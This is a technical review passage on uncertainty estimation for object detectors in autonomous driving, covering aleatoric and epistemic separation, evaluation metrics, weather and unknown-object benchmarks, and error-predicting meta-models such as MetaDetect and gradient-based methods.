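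If the two estimates measure different things, the epistemic one should be better at flagging altered images or images from a different camera, and the aleatoric one should better match disagreement among the doctors. For most combinations and tasks, the expected estimate performed better. Ensembles had the best results overall, and an ensemble of ordinary networks did well on every task.

The separation was still incomplete. Without an ensemble, how well the epistemic estimate flagged altered images depended partly on how the researchers had modelled ambiguity, especially for the lung scans, although that choice should have mattered little. Christensen and colleagues caution that their metric compares task performance and doesn't directly measure how much the two estimates depend on each other.

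The epistemic estimate was also very small, averaging less than a fifth of the aleatoric estimate in every combination with an epistemic component. At least 83% of the average total was therefore aleatoric. Multiplying the epistemic part by a constant before adding the two didn't solve the problem.

### Why the estimates become entangled

Both estimates usually come from the same outputs of the same network, which *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) identifies as one reason they are correlated. It tests giving each estimate its own part of the network and its own training target. The aleatoric part learns from ambiguity in the labels, and the epistemic part learns from errors that could be reduced. On five benchmarks with ambiguous labels, this separation greatly lowered the correlation without harming the predictions.

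Separate outputs can't help if the features they share have already lost the relevant information. A network may convert a tricycle into nearly the same internal values as a car, and every later calculation then treats it as a car. Wizgall and colleagues reduced this "feature collapse" with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch or shrink differences between inputs. This raised the correlation with the true epistemic value by 0.10 to 0.11 for four methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features, but didn't help ensembles or dropout.

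The predicted variance can also be wrong on unfamiliar objects, because it is learned. Suppose five detectors all place the edge of a tricycle at 200 pixels but predict variances of 4, 9, 25, 64 and 100. The variance formula gives an aleatoric part of 40.4 and an epistemic part of zero. The disagreement about the variance is a clear sign of epistemic uncertainty, but the formula calculates the epistemic part only from differences in the predicted positions.

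Something similar may have happened in *Capturing Object Detection Uncertainty in Multi-Layer Grid Maps* (2019), a study of laser-based detection. The aleatoric estimates behaved much like the epistemic ones, and the researchers doubted that sensor noise alone could explain how the aleatoric estimates varied with distance. They suspected that a shortage of training examples at short range was partly responsible.

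### Disagreement shrinks in large models

Epistemic estimates based on disagreement can also fall without any gain in knowledge. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) starts with groups of networks whose predictions are averaged. If individual networks place a box edge with a variance of 8 square pixels, the averages of separate groups of 16 networks will have a variance of only 8/16 = 0.5 square pixels. Comparing the group averages would suggest that the uncertainty had almost vanished, although the networks within each group still disagreed as much as before.

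Kirsch demonstrated this by dividing 24 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of one to twelve. As the groups grew, their average predictions disagreed less about photographs of house numbers, which were absent from training, and the disagreement became less useful for recognising those photographs.

Kirsch hypothesizes that a single large network behaves like an ensemble because it averages over many internal parts. When he trained ensembles on handwritten digits, their members disagreed less as he made the networks wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. He then extracted ten different sub-networks from one wide network and recovered most of the lost disagreement. Kirsch acknowledges that these results fit his hypothesis but do not prove it, and his results with larger, pretrained image classifiers were mixed.

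A smaller estimate can be just as useful. The wider digit classifiers were slightly better at recognising pictures of clothing as unfamiliar, which again requires only that the estimates rank images well. But a developer who replaces a small detector with a large one can't treat a fall in disagreement as proof that the new detector has learned more, and needs to check the old warning threshold before reusing it.

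### What detector studies have tested

Most detector studies have observed how the estimates vary with conditions on the road, without controlling both sources of uncertainty. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (2018) examined how the estimates vary with distance for vehicles in laser scans, which contain fewer points on distant objects. For location, the aleatoric estimates had correlations with distance of 0.41 to 0.57, and the epistemic estimates had correlations of −0.05 to 0.20.

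Kraus and Dietmayer (2019), in *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection*, found a similar pattern with a camera. They added variance outputs and dropout to YOLOv3 and trained it to detect pedestrians. Each YOLOv3 box belongs to a fixed cell of the image, so they could average the same box over many passes without matching boxes. The aleatoric variance rose as more of the pedestrian was hidden, while the epistemic estimate did not.

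These results agree with the top row of the table, and Feng and colleagues cite several early studies as confirming that both estimates behave as expected. But distance and occlusion are imperfect substitutes for noise, because distant or heavily occluded objects may also be rare in the training data. None of these studies varied both label noise and the amount of training data in the same detector.

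Kumar and colleagues tested correlation and model size in detectors in 2025, and Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues tested added noise and two unfamiliar driving datasets in 2026. Neither group ran the full two-by-two test, and no one seems to have published one for a camera-based detector. The strongest evidence about separation therefore comes from other tasks and may not transfer to detection. Even between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, both image classification datasets, Mucsányi and colleagues found that the ranking of methods changed substantially on nine of thirteen tasks.

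De Jong and colleagues trained three classification networks on CIFAR-10 from the same weights, pretrained on ImageNet. The epistemic estimates were tiny, and the disentanglement error was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for networks trained from scratch. Developers often start detectors from pretrained weights too, and an ensemble of detectors that all start from the same weights might have the same problem.

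### Can imperfect scores still be useful?

Two uncertainty scores may be useful even if they aren't perfectly separate. Mucsányi and colleagues take a similar view, and recommend choosing a different estimator for each task instead of expecting one formula to supply both scores. In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) apply both scores to classification. They reject explanations of a model's decision when the epistemic score is high, and use the aleatoric score to choose between two types of explanation for the remaining cases. Their experiments support both uses.

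The reply is convincing when mistaking one kind of uncertainty for the other does little harm. If a car slows down for every uncertain detection, the source of the uncertainty doesn't affect its response, so total uncertainty might work just as well. A team choosing images to label needs only a useful ranking, and can test whether ranking by the epistemic score gives better results than ranking by total uncertainty.

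The difference between the two estimates matters more when they call for different remedies. De Jong and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar object, which a person might recognise, and a hidden one, which needs a new picture. They warn that, in practice, hiding an object can raise both estimates. A pedestrian hidden by fog could therefore have a high epistemic score, and developers might spend months collecting more foggy photographs when the car needs a thermal camera. The developers could first add a small batch of these photographs to the training set and measure whether errors on similar scenes fall.

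## Do uncertainty estimates warn of bad weather, unknown objects and missed objects?

An uncertainty score can warn of a detector's mistakes if it is usually higher for wrong detections than for right ones. In a 2025 benchmark with fog and rain, a score based on the detector's own confidence separated wrong detections from right ones better than an ensemble, dropout or an evidential output. Scores based on a network's internal values can flag unknown objects better, but only when the detector has drawn a box around the object. An object without a box has no score, so warning of missed objects requires a monitor that assesses the whole image.

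### How to grade a warning

Suppose a detector makes four correct detections with uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four wrong ones with uncertainties of 0.25, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Researchers commonly use three measures of how well such scores separate correct detections from wrong ones.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Here the wrong detection has the higher uncertainty in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.81. It would be 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

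The false positive rate at 95% recall, or FPR95, is the share of wrong detections that a system accepts when its threshold is loose enough to keep 95% of the right ones. With only four right detections, keeping 95% means keeping all four. The threshold is then 0.6, which lets through two of the four wrong detections, so the FPR95 is 50%. "Recall" here means the share of the detector's right detections that the system keeps, not the share of objects in the street that the detector finds.

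The minimum uncertainty error is the average of the share of right detections rejected and the share of wrong detections accepted, at the threshold where this average is lowest. A threshold of 0.3 rejects one of the four right detections and accepts one of the four wrong ones, so the error is 25%, and no other threshold gives a lower error.

None of the three measures counts missed objects, so a detector that reported only the two clearest cars in a crowded street, plus one obvious false detection, could score perfectly on all three.

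Hall, Dayoub and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Object Detection*, proposed a measure that does count misses, called probability-based detection quality (PDQ). It applies to detectors that give each pixel a probability *P* of lying inside the box. For each match between a detection and a real object,

spatial quality = exp(−(*L*<sub>FG</sub> + *L*<sub>BG</sub>))

match quality = √(spatial quality × label quality)

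*L*<sub>FG</sub> is the average of −log *P* over the object's pixels. *L*<sub>BG</sub> adds up −log(1 − *P*) over pixels outside the hand-drawn box and divides by the number of object pixels. Label quality is the probability that the detector gave to the true class. *A Mask-RCNN Baseline for Probabilistic Object Detection* (2019) gives the final step, which is equivalent to

PDQ = sum of match qualities / (true positives + false positives + misses)

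If a detector finds three objects with a match quality of 0.6 each, misses a fourth and reports one that isn't there, its PDQ is 1.8 / 5 = 0.36. PDQ needs no IoU threshold because any match with a quality above zero counts as a true positive (*The Probabilistic Object Detection Challenge*, 2019).

PDQ heavily penalises false certainty about edges. A box that cuts off a tenth of a pedestrian's pixels but is otherwise perfect has a spatial quality of 0.40 if the detector gave those pixels a probability of 0.0001, but 0.93 if it gave them 0.5. Hall and colleagues found that conventional detectors did poorly for this reason, and that a version of SSD with dropout did better.

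Feng and colleagues point out that PDQ depends on the chosen confidence threshold, because users have to discard low-scoring detections before computing it. PDQ also evaluates total uncertainty without separating the aleatoric and epistemic parts. The more recent tests below mostly use AUROC and related measures.

### Fog and rain

In the thesis *Increasing Trustworthiness of Edge AI by Adding Uncertainty Estimation to Object Detection*, Hofstätter (2025) compared four versions of YOLO11n, a small real-time detector. The baseline used one minus the confidence score as its uncertainty. The second version had an ensemble of three classification heads, the third made 15 dropout passes through the head, and the fourth had an evidential output based on Park's evidence head.

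Hofstätter trained each version on Cityscapes, which has street scenes from European cities, mostly in clear weather. He then tested each one on Cityscapes images with artificial fog or rain added, and on BDD100K and nuImages, two large driving datasets with varied weather.

| Version | AUROC in fog | AUROC in rain | FPR95, average of four test sets | Minimum uncertainty error, average | Images per second |
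|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus confidence | 0.905 | 0.901 | 50.9% | 17.8% | 715 |
| Evidential | 0.898 | 0.897 | 52.9% | 18.0% | 718 |
| Dropout | 0.831 | 0.800 | 71.9% | 24.4% | 213 |
| Ensemble | 0.814 | 0.803 | 74.0% | 24.5% | 518 |

The baseline also had the best average AUROC when Hofstätter repeated the experiment with training images from KITTI, at 0.898, compared with 0.891 for the evidential version and about 0.80 for the other two. netidee's *Final Evaluation and Conclusion* (2025) gives speeds across both experiments of about 750 images per second for the baseline and 200 for dropout on a data-centre graphics processor. On an ordinary processor, the baseline processed 21 images per second and dropout fewer than 7.

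Even with the baseline score, which performed best, a system would have to accept about half of the wrong detections to keep 95% of the right ones. The baseline's recall averaged only 25.5% across the four test sets, and the uncertainty measures do not cover the objects it missed.

Hofstätter's results come from one small model, so they give limited support for a general conclusion. He started from pretrained weights, trained only the classification and uncertainty outputs, and froze the rest of the network. The three ensemble heads therefore received the same internal features, which left less room for their predictions to differ than with three separately trained detectors. He also scored the ensemble and dropout versions by total entropy, so the comparison provides little evidence about their epistemic part alone. In an earlier test by Miller and colleagues, SSD with 20 dropout passes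 and the best grouping rule had a lower uncertainty error than the ordinary detector, the opposite of Hofstätter's result.

Fog and rain change how familiar objects look but add no new classes, and Hofstätter suggests that a test based on them may depend more on data uncertainty than on model uncertainty. The result is a good reason to include the plain confidence score in any comparison, but not to give up on ensembles for unknown objects, which the benchmark didn't contain.

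A score that ranks detections well still needs a threshold, and a threshold chosen for one kind of weather may fail in another. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) studied this with YOLOv8x, a much larger detector, on real traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sand. The target was to miss at most 20% of objects. With a single confidence threshold for all conditions, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog. A separate threshold for each condition brought the miss rate below 20% in all of them, but with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

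Results were worse at night on BDD100K, where a threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects. Bringing the miss rate back to 20% produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Using separate thresholds for different conditions also requires the car to detect which one applies, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not identify fog specifically.

### Unknown objects with a box

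Epistemic estimates should work best on unfamiliar objects. Miller and colleagues tested this in 2021 with GMM-Det, which flags a detection when its logits lie far from those of familiar objects. To make some classes unknown to the detector, they removed every image containing them from the training data. The detector learned 15 of the 20 Pascal VOC classes in one experiment and 50 of the 80 COCO classes in another. A third test used a humanoid robot's pictures of hand-held objects.

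The table shows the share of correct detections that Faster R-CNN kept when the threshold was set to reject 95% of the unknown objects the detector had labelled as familiar.

| Uncertainty score | Pascal VOC | COCO | Robot's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, one detector | 48.7% | 59.6% | 33.3% |
| Entropy, ensemble of five | 55.0% | 60.0% | 32.1% |
| GMM-Det | 70.2% | 69.5% | 54.7% |

Even with five separately trained detectors, the ensemble added almost nothing on two of the three datasets. GMM-Det was clearly better on all three, but even in its best result it lost 30% of the correct detections.

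On COCO, the AUROC values were 0.903, 0.906 and 0.924, a difference of at most 0.021. The gap of ten percentage points in the table appears only at strict thresholds, where a safety engineer would want to operate. The AUROC gap is smaller because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use on a road.

Miller and colleagues could locate the 95% point because their test images had labels for the unknown objects. A developer has no such labels for objects that nobody has anticipated. Miller and colleagues recommend using misclassified familiar objects instead to choose the threshold, but this cannot guarantee the same rejection rate for an unknown object such as a motorised tricycle.

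### Unknown objects that the detector ignores

Results like these cover only the unknown objects that the detector put a box around. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) looked for the unknown objects that detectors missed, and found two faults in the benchmark that most earlier studies of this kind had used.

The older benchmark tests detectors on photographs that are supposed to contain none of the training classes, so it counts every detection as an error. Many of the photographs contain people or dining tables, which are training classes, and the benchmark counts correct detections of them as errors too.

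The second fault is that photographs with no detections do not affect AUROC or FPR95. Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K detected nothing in 59% of the test photographs from one source and 45% of those from the other, so the published results for those detectors covered only about half of the photographs.

Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping images, added new ones and used the labels of the unknown objects to count how many the detector flagged as unknown, mistook for familiar objects or missed. Suppose a test set contains ten camels, and the detector flags one as unknown, labels two as horses and misses seven. Its recall for unknown objects is 10%, and its normalised open-set error, the share of unknown objects mistaken for familiar ones, is 20%. AUROC would use only the three camels that the detector drew boxes around.

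They also sorted the 7,767 images by how closely the unknown objects resemble the training classes. For detectors trained on Pascal VOC, a fox or a zebra is "near" because the training classes include dogs and horses. For detectors trained on BDD100K's street scenes, everyday photographs are "farther". Across Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, the methods correctly identified about 14% of near unknown objects on average. In the farther group, methods that used the detector's final outputs found about 3%, and those that used only internal features found about 9%.

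Near objects were easier to find but also more often mistaken for familiar ones. AUROC and FPR95 showed no clear trend with distance, so the main result was not visible in those metrics. A method like GMM-Det can only reject objects that the detector has boxed. It has a chance to reject a motorised tricycle, which resembles a car and will probably get a box and a wrong label, but not a mattress lying in the road if it gets no box.

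These percentages depend on the score threshold as well as the method. The detectors discarded low-scoring boxes first, so a lower threshold would have left more unknown objects to flag. The farther photographs also show different surroundings from the training images, which may explain part of the drop.

Another approach is to train the detector to find strange objects. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) inserts artificial objects into street images and trains the detector to recognise them as an additional class. On RoadAnomaly, a set of street scenes with unusual objects, the detector scored 60.9 out of 100 for large objects, 13.6 for medium ones and 3.7 for small ones. Small objects are often distant, and an early warning would be most useful for distant objects. Twenty of the inserted kinds of object, including tyres and various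 animals, also appear in the test sets, so not all the test objects were strictly unknown.

### People the detector misses

A detector can also miss an object of a class well represented in its training data, and the car's other software then gets no warning.

A detector may still produce some evidence of an object it misses. *SparseVoxelDet* (2026) traces the causes of 15,215 misses by a drone detector that uses an event camera, which records changes in brightness. In 67.6% of the misses, the detector had found the drone but scored it below the threshold. In another 21.7%, the box was badly placed, and in 8.7%, non-maximum suppression had deleted the box. Only 2.0% of the misses had no box overlapping the drone at any recorded score.

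Lowering the threshold would recover many such objects, but the night-time results of Taylor and colleagues show that it can also cause many false alarms. The proportions may also differ for street cameras and pedestrians. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring laser-based detectors, warns that a missed object may leave no candidate box.

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) built a monitor that accepts or rejects whole images. They labelled each COCO training image "unsafe" if the detector YOLOv8l had missed at least one person in it, and "safe" otherwise. The monitor takes YOLOv8l's internal features and a description of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision model trained without labels. It converts each into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. Training makes the angle small for safe images and large for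 unsafe ones, and the monitor rejects images with a large angle.

Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor would wrongly reject 5% of safe images. YOLOv8l found 84.5% of the people in the COCO test images that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all the test images. For photographs with rain, snow or fog, it found 71.4% in the accepted images and 66.1% in all of them. Across six unfamiliar styles of image, including sketches, cartoons and bad weather, it found an average of 34.2% in the accepted images and 29.1% in all of them.

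Recall rises because the monitor rejects many of the images in which the detector missed a person, but it doesn't find those people. The car must do something safe whenever the monitor rejects an image, and this would happen more often than the 5% false-alarm rate suggests. If 40 of 100 images contain a missed person, and the monitor rejects 30 of those and 3 (5%) of the other 60, the car receives a warning for 33 of the 100 images.

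The best of three methods that flag unfamiliar images was barely better than chance at separating safe from unsafe COCO images, with an AUROC of 0.543, compared with 0.929 for the new monitor. YOLOv8l had been trained on COCO, so these images were familiar in kind, but it still missed people in them. A monitor that detects only novelty will therefore not flag an ordinary street scene in which the detector misses a half-hidden pedestrian.

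The comparison favours the new monitor, however, because it learned from examples of failure and the other three methods did not. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the angle with an ordinary classification layer trained on the same labels, the result fell only from 84.5% to 83.7%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the labels and the combined features rather than the angle. *LFA* (2026), another monitor for camera-based detectors, also learns from images labelled by whether the detector missed anything.

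In bad weather, the monitor reduces misses among accepted images by only about 16%, compared with 57% on ordinary COCO images. It also covers only people, doesn't indicate where the missed person is, and requires running a second large network on every image. Zimmermann and colleagues leave the resulting delay to future work.

### What rejecting detections costs

Deleting uncertain boxes removes false detections, but every correct box deleted by mistake becomes a missed object. In *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection*, Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off with the small detector EfficientDet-D0. They set a limit, such as losing at most 5% of correct detections, and searched for the weighted sum of uncertainty scores that removed the most false detections within that limit.

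With a permitted loss of 5%, the best combination removed 72% of false detections on KITTI, 38% on BDD100K and 46% on CODA, a collection of rare and difficult road scenes. Lowering the permitted loss to 2% roughly halved the number of false detections removed.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the search weighted the epistemic uncertainty of box positions, estimated with dropout, at 0.03 on KITTI and zero on the other two datasets. The results depended almost entirely on class entropy and the predicted variance. Leaving out dropout changed them by less than two percentage points and avoided a fivefold increase in running time. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues assume that noisy images, rather than a lack of training images, caused most of the errors. This agrees with Hofstätter's results in fog and rain. It also has the same limitation, because the CODA test used only classes that the detector already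 knew.

Removing false detections looks more effective in percentages than in counts. On KITTI, the detector made about 20 false detections for every 1,000 correct ones, so removing 72% of the false detections at a loss of 5% of the correct ones deletes 14 false boxes and 50 correct ones. On BDD100K, with about 310 false detections per 1,000 correct ones, the same 5% loss removes roughly 118 false boxes along with 50 correct ones. These figures are rough because the removal rates are averages over several IoU thresholds.

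Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues derive a condition for when the trade improves the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

share of correct lost × (correct + false + missed) ≤ share of false removed × false

On BDD100K, the condition already held at IoU thresholds below 0.5. On KITTI, it held only at a threshold of 0.8, where many loosely placed boxes count as false detections. Better detectors have less to gain from rejection.

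F1 weights false alarms and missed objects equally, which is rarely right on a road. Taylor and colleagues instead let the user choose λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. If a box has a probability *p* of being real, deleting it has an expected loss of λ*p*, and keeping it has one of 1 − *p*. The system should therefore keep the box whenever *p* is at least 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 9, it keeps every box with at least a 10% chance of being real.

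By the same reasoning, rejecting uncertain boxes on BDD100K, which deletes 50 correct boxes and 118 false ones, is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. On KITTI, a false alarm would have to be about 3.5 times as bad as a miss for rejection to be worthwhile. Few engineers would accept either ratio for pedestrians. As Hammam suggests, a planner can instead keep uncertain boxes and slow the car down for them, but the car will then slow down for false detections too.

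## How can a simpler model predict a detector's errors?

Developers can train a second, much smaller model to estimate whether a detection is right, or how far off its box is likely to be. This error predictor is a type of meta-model, which is a simpler model of another model. It learns from a table of the detector's past successes and failures.

Some error predictors take the detector's outputs or internal calculations as input, so they work only after the detector has processed an image. Others use conditions in the scene, such as a pedestrian's distance from the camera and how much of the pedestrian a parked car hides. Engineers can specify these conditions without an image, so they can use the second type while still designing the car. These predictors' results depend heavily on which conditions the engineers thought to include.

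### MetaDetect: learning from discarded boxes

In *MetaDetect*, Schubert, Kahl and Rottmann (2020) use the boxes that non-maximum suppression deletes as evidence. They reason that a box with many deleted duplicates is more likely to be right than one with few.

MetaDetect describes each final box with 46 numbers plus one probability per class. The 46 numbers include a count of the duplicates, the box's score, position and size, and the spread of the duplicates' scores, positions and sizes. Training then takes four steps.

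1. Run the finished detector on labelled images.
2. Make a table with one row per detection, containing the numbers above.
3. Add each detection's true IoU with the hand-drawn box.
4. Train one small model to predict whether the IoU is at least 0.5, and another to predict the IoU itself.

Schubert and colleagues tried three types of small model, none of which requires retraining the detector. The best was gradient boosting, which builds a sequence of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

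MetaDetect separated right from wrong detections better than an error predictor that received only the confidence score. Its AUROC was 0.023 higher on average across all the settings tested. The largest gain, from 0.806 to 0.898, came with YOLOv3 on COCO after boxes with scores below 0.5 were discarded.

Their highest AUROC, 0.9993 for Faster R-CNN on KITTI, is less impressive than it looks, since the detector's score alone reached 0.9982. In that test they kept boxes with scores as low as one in a trillion, which adds many boxes easy to recognise as wrong. They also suspected this detector had overfitted its training data.

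Some detections that counted as false had a high predicted chance of being right. When Schubert and colleagues looked at some of these, they found real objects that the annotators had not labelled. An error predictor can therefore help find mistakes in the labels as well as in the detections.

### Gradients: how much would the network have to change?

During training, software computes a gradient, which gives how much and in which direction each weight should change to reduce the loss. The worse the network handles an example, the larger the gradient usually is. Computing the gradient requires a correct label, which a moving car doesn't have.

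Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors*, use the detection itself as the label. They compute the gradient that would result if the detection were correct, but leave the weights unchanged. In the simplest case, a single softmax layer, the size of this gradient is

‖*g*‖ = ‖*p* − *y*‖ × ‖*h*‖

Here *p* is the list of class probabilities, *y* has a 1 for the predicted class and a 0 for every other class, and *h* is the list of internal features that enter the layer. The double bars mean the length of a list, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

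The first factor is 0.73 for probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, but only 0.11 for the motorised tricycle that a detector labels "car" with a score of 0.91. The tricycle's gradient will therefore be small unless its internal features are unusually large. Riedlinger and colleagues note that the gradient is small whenever the network strongly favours one class, so this part of the method shares a weakness with the confidence score.

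Detectors need a further adjustment because their training loss compares all the boxes in an image with all the labels. If a detected pedestrian were the only label, the gradient would also penalise a correct box around a nearby car. Riedlinger and colleagues therefore compare the detection only with the overlapping candidate boxes of the same class that non-maximum suppression would merge into it. The location loss would be zero if the pedestrian's box were compared only with itself, but it is above zero if, for example, the final box puts the left edge at 200 pixels and the candidates put it at 200, 203 and 212.

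For YOLOv3, the method computes a gradient for each of the last two layers and each of three parts of the loss (existence, class and location). It summarises each of these six gradients with six numbers, such as the largest entry and overall length. An error predictor that uses gradient boosting, as in MetaDetect, takes the resulting 36 numbers per box as input.

### Comparison with scores, dropout and ensembles

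Riedlinger and colleagues trained the same type of error predictor on different sets of features from YOLOv3. In the table, *R*<sup>2</sup> is the share of the variation in IoU that the predictor accounts for, so 1 is perfect.

| Information given to the error predictor | AUROC, COCO | AUROC, KITTI | *R*<sup>2</sup> for IoU, COCO | *R*<sup>2</sup> for IoU, KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 0.830 | 0.965 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
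| 30 dropout passes | 0.890 | 0.976 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.890 | 0.980 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| MetaDetect | 0.872 | 0.982 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| Gradients | 0.881 | 0.980 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| All of the last four together | 0.917 | 0.987 | 0.56 | 0.89 |

MetaDetect and the gradients each need only one forward pass, yet they did about as well as an ensemble of five networks on KITTI and nearly as well on COCO. On a desktop graphics card, the plain detector processed 43 images per second. Adding gradients from the last layer lowered this to 35, while dropout lowered it to 31 and the ensemble to 9.

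Dropout and the ensemble beat the confidence score in the experiments by Riedlinger and colleagues, who trained a model to combine many statistics from the repeated passes. Neither method beat it in Hofstätter's tests in fog and rain, where he scored them by entropy alone. Some of their disadvantage in those tests may have come from the use of entropy rather than from the repeated passes, since the entropy of a single YOLOv3 had an AUROC of only 0.765 in Riedlinger and colleagues' experiments on COCO.

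The two research groups also got different results when they added dropout to MetaDetect. Schubert and colleagues saw no improvement from ten passes. In an earlier version of the gradient paper, Riedlinger and colleagues (2021) used 30 passes and reported that the AUROC on COCO rose from 0.872 to 0.909. Schubert and colleagues noted that their passes hardly differed, so their result probably reflects how they set up dropout.

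An error predictor adds less when the detector is stronger. For Cascade R-CNN on COCO, the score alone had an AUROC of 0.941, and neither MetaDetect nor the gradients beat it. Combining the two raised the AUROC only to 0.948. They helped more with predicting the IoU, where *R*<sup>2</sup> rose from 0.56 to 0.62.

The predicted probabilities were also well calibrated. On Pascal VOC, YOLOv3's scores differed from the actual share of correct detections by 4 percentage points on average. For MetaDetect and the gradients, the difference was at most half a point.

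The benefit on the road depends on how serious a miss is compared with a false detection. Riedlinger and colleagues (2021) examined pedestrian detection on KITTI test images containing 1,152 pedestrians. When they allowed at most 50 misses, a threshold on the score produced about 1,200 false detections. Using the gradients cut this to between 600 and 700, and using all the features together cut it to about 450. But when misses and false detections counted equally, the score alone gave the fewest total errors, about 350.

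### What these predictors leave open

The gradient paper's title refers to epistemic uncertainty, but the error predictor estimates the chance of a mistake from any cause. If detections of pedestrians in fog and of unfamiliar vehicles are both wrong 40% of the time, a perfect error predictor gives both the same output, even though more training images would mainly help with the vehicles.

The error predictor also has epistemic uncertainty, because it learned from a limited table. If every row came from a clear day, its estimates in fog are extrapolations. Riedlinger and colleagues did not test unknown objects. In the 2021 version, they warn that the error predictor adds another way for a system to fail and needs extensive testing under domain shift before it is used in safety-critical applications.

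MetaDetect and the gradient method can keep a correct box that would otherwise be discarded for its low score, but they can't add a box for a pedestrian if the detector produced none.

### Predicting errors from scene conditions

In *Safety Assessment*, Kurzidem, Misik and colleagues (2022) wanted a model that would show safety engineers how conditions in an open context affect a detector. They studied YOLOv5 in the following steps.

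1. Select features of the object and its surroundings that matter for safety.
2. Pair these features with YOLOv5's outputs in a table, a step that Misik (2022), in *Simulative Uncertainty Analysis of Camera-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, also describes.
3. Use three outputs as targets: the softmax score, the shift of the box's centre and the shift in its size.
4. Train random forests to predict the targets from the features.
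5. Check where the predictions are reliable.

A few invented rows show what such a table could look like.

| Distance | Part hidden | Contrast | Score | Centre shift | Size shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 0% | High | 0.94 | 1 pixel | 2% |
| 35 m | 40% | High | 0.71 | 6 pixels | 18% |
| 35 m | 40% | Low | 0.48 | 9 pixels | 25% |

A decision tree sorts the rows through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the distance is more than 30 metres. For a new object, it predicts the average score of the training rows in the same final group. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each built from a different random sample of the rows. An engineer can trace a low predicted score back through the tests to the conditions behind it, which is much harder with the millions of weights in YOLOv5.

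Kurzidem and colleagues found that the forests reliably predicted the softmax score only within certain limits, and shifts in the box's centre and size only when those shifts were small.

The way forests average may partly explain the second result. If a tree groups nine objects that have a centre shift of 2 pixels with a tenth that has a shift of 30, it predicts 4.8 pixels for all ten, which is somewhat too high for nine and far too low for the tenth. A forest of this kind also can't predict a shift larger than any in its training table.

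Large shifts matter most for safety. For a pedestrian whose box is 40 pixels wide, a sideways shift of 2 pixels leaves an IoU of 0.90, while a shift of 30 pixels reduces it to 0.14. A forest that is accurate only for small shifts could help engineers estimate ordinary measurement error, but it couldn't reliably identify the conditions that cause the largest shifts.

### Predicting which objects a detector misses

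In *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection*, Ponn, Kröger and Diermeyer (2020) used random forests to predict whether a detector would find a given object. They tested SSD, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet on 36,000 nuScenes images containing about 126,000 labelled objects.

Ponn and colleagues' table has one row per real object, so it includes the objects that the detectors missed. MetaDetect's table omits missed objects because it has one row per detection. However, Ponn and colleagues' table has no rows for false detections, such as a poster that a detector labels "person", because conditions had been recorded only for real objects.

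They began with 22 conditions and dropped seven that largely repeated information in the others. For example, they removed the "night" label because they already had the time of day. The remaining 15 included the object's class, distance, rotation and occlusion. They trained a forest for each detector on 70% of the images and tested it on the rest.

The forests correctly predicted whether the detector found an object in 84.8% of cases for SSD, 81.4% for Faster R-CNN and 82.6% for RetinaNet. RetinaNet found about 69% of the objects in the forest's test set, so always predicting "found" would have been right 69% of the time. SSD found fewer than half of the objects, so always predicting "missed" would have been right only about 53% of the time. Using the conditions therefore improved on a constant guess more for SSD than for RetinaNet.

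The forest correctly predicted the outcome for 87.1% of the objects that RetinaNet detected but only 72.6% of those it missed. It wrongly predicted that RetinaNet would detect the other 27.4% of the missed objects, because the recorded conditions looked good enough for detection.

An object's size in the image had the largest effect on recall, which rose from zero for the smallest boxes to almost 90% for larger ones. The detectors needed a box area of at least 200 to 400 pixels. Recall was about 20 percentage points lower for objects seen from the side than for those seen from the front or back. The detectors were roughly 10% more likely to correctly detect an adult than a child.

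Ponn and colleagues explained individual predictions using Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. The value for distance, for example, is the average change in the prediction when distance is added to different combinations of the other conditions. In one image, the forest predicted a 60% chance that a pedestrian would be detected, compared with an average of 63% for all objects. The pedestrian's short distance and full visibility within the image raised the prediction, while the small box and the class "pedestrian" lowered it by slightly more.

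Across 1,000 objects, occlusion and class had the largest average contributions, and rain had the smallest. Ponn and colleagues warn that the conditions are still correlated, so the exact contributions are uncertain. They also note that the dataset had no images with very strong glare, which explains why glare seemed to matter little. A low contribution can therefore mean that a condition is harmless or that the data contain too few examples of it. Ponn and colleagues also say their list of conditions is "certainly not complete".

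### Can a moving car use the same information?

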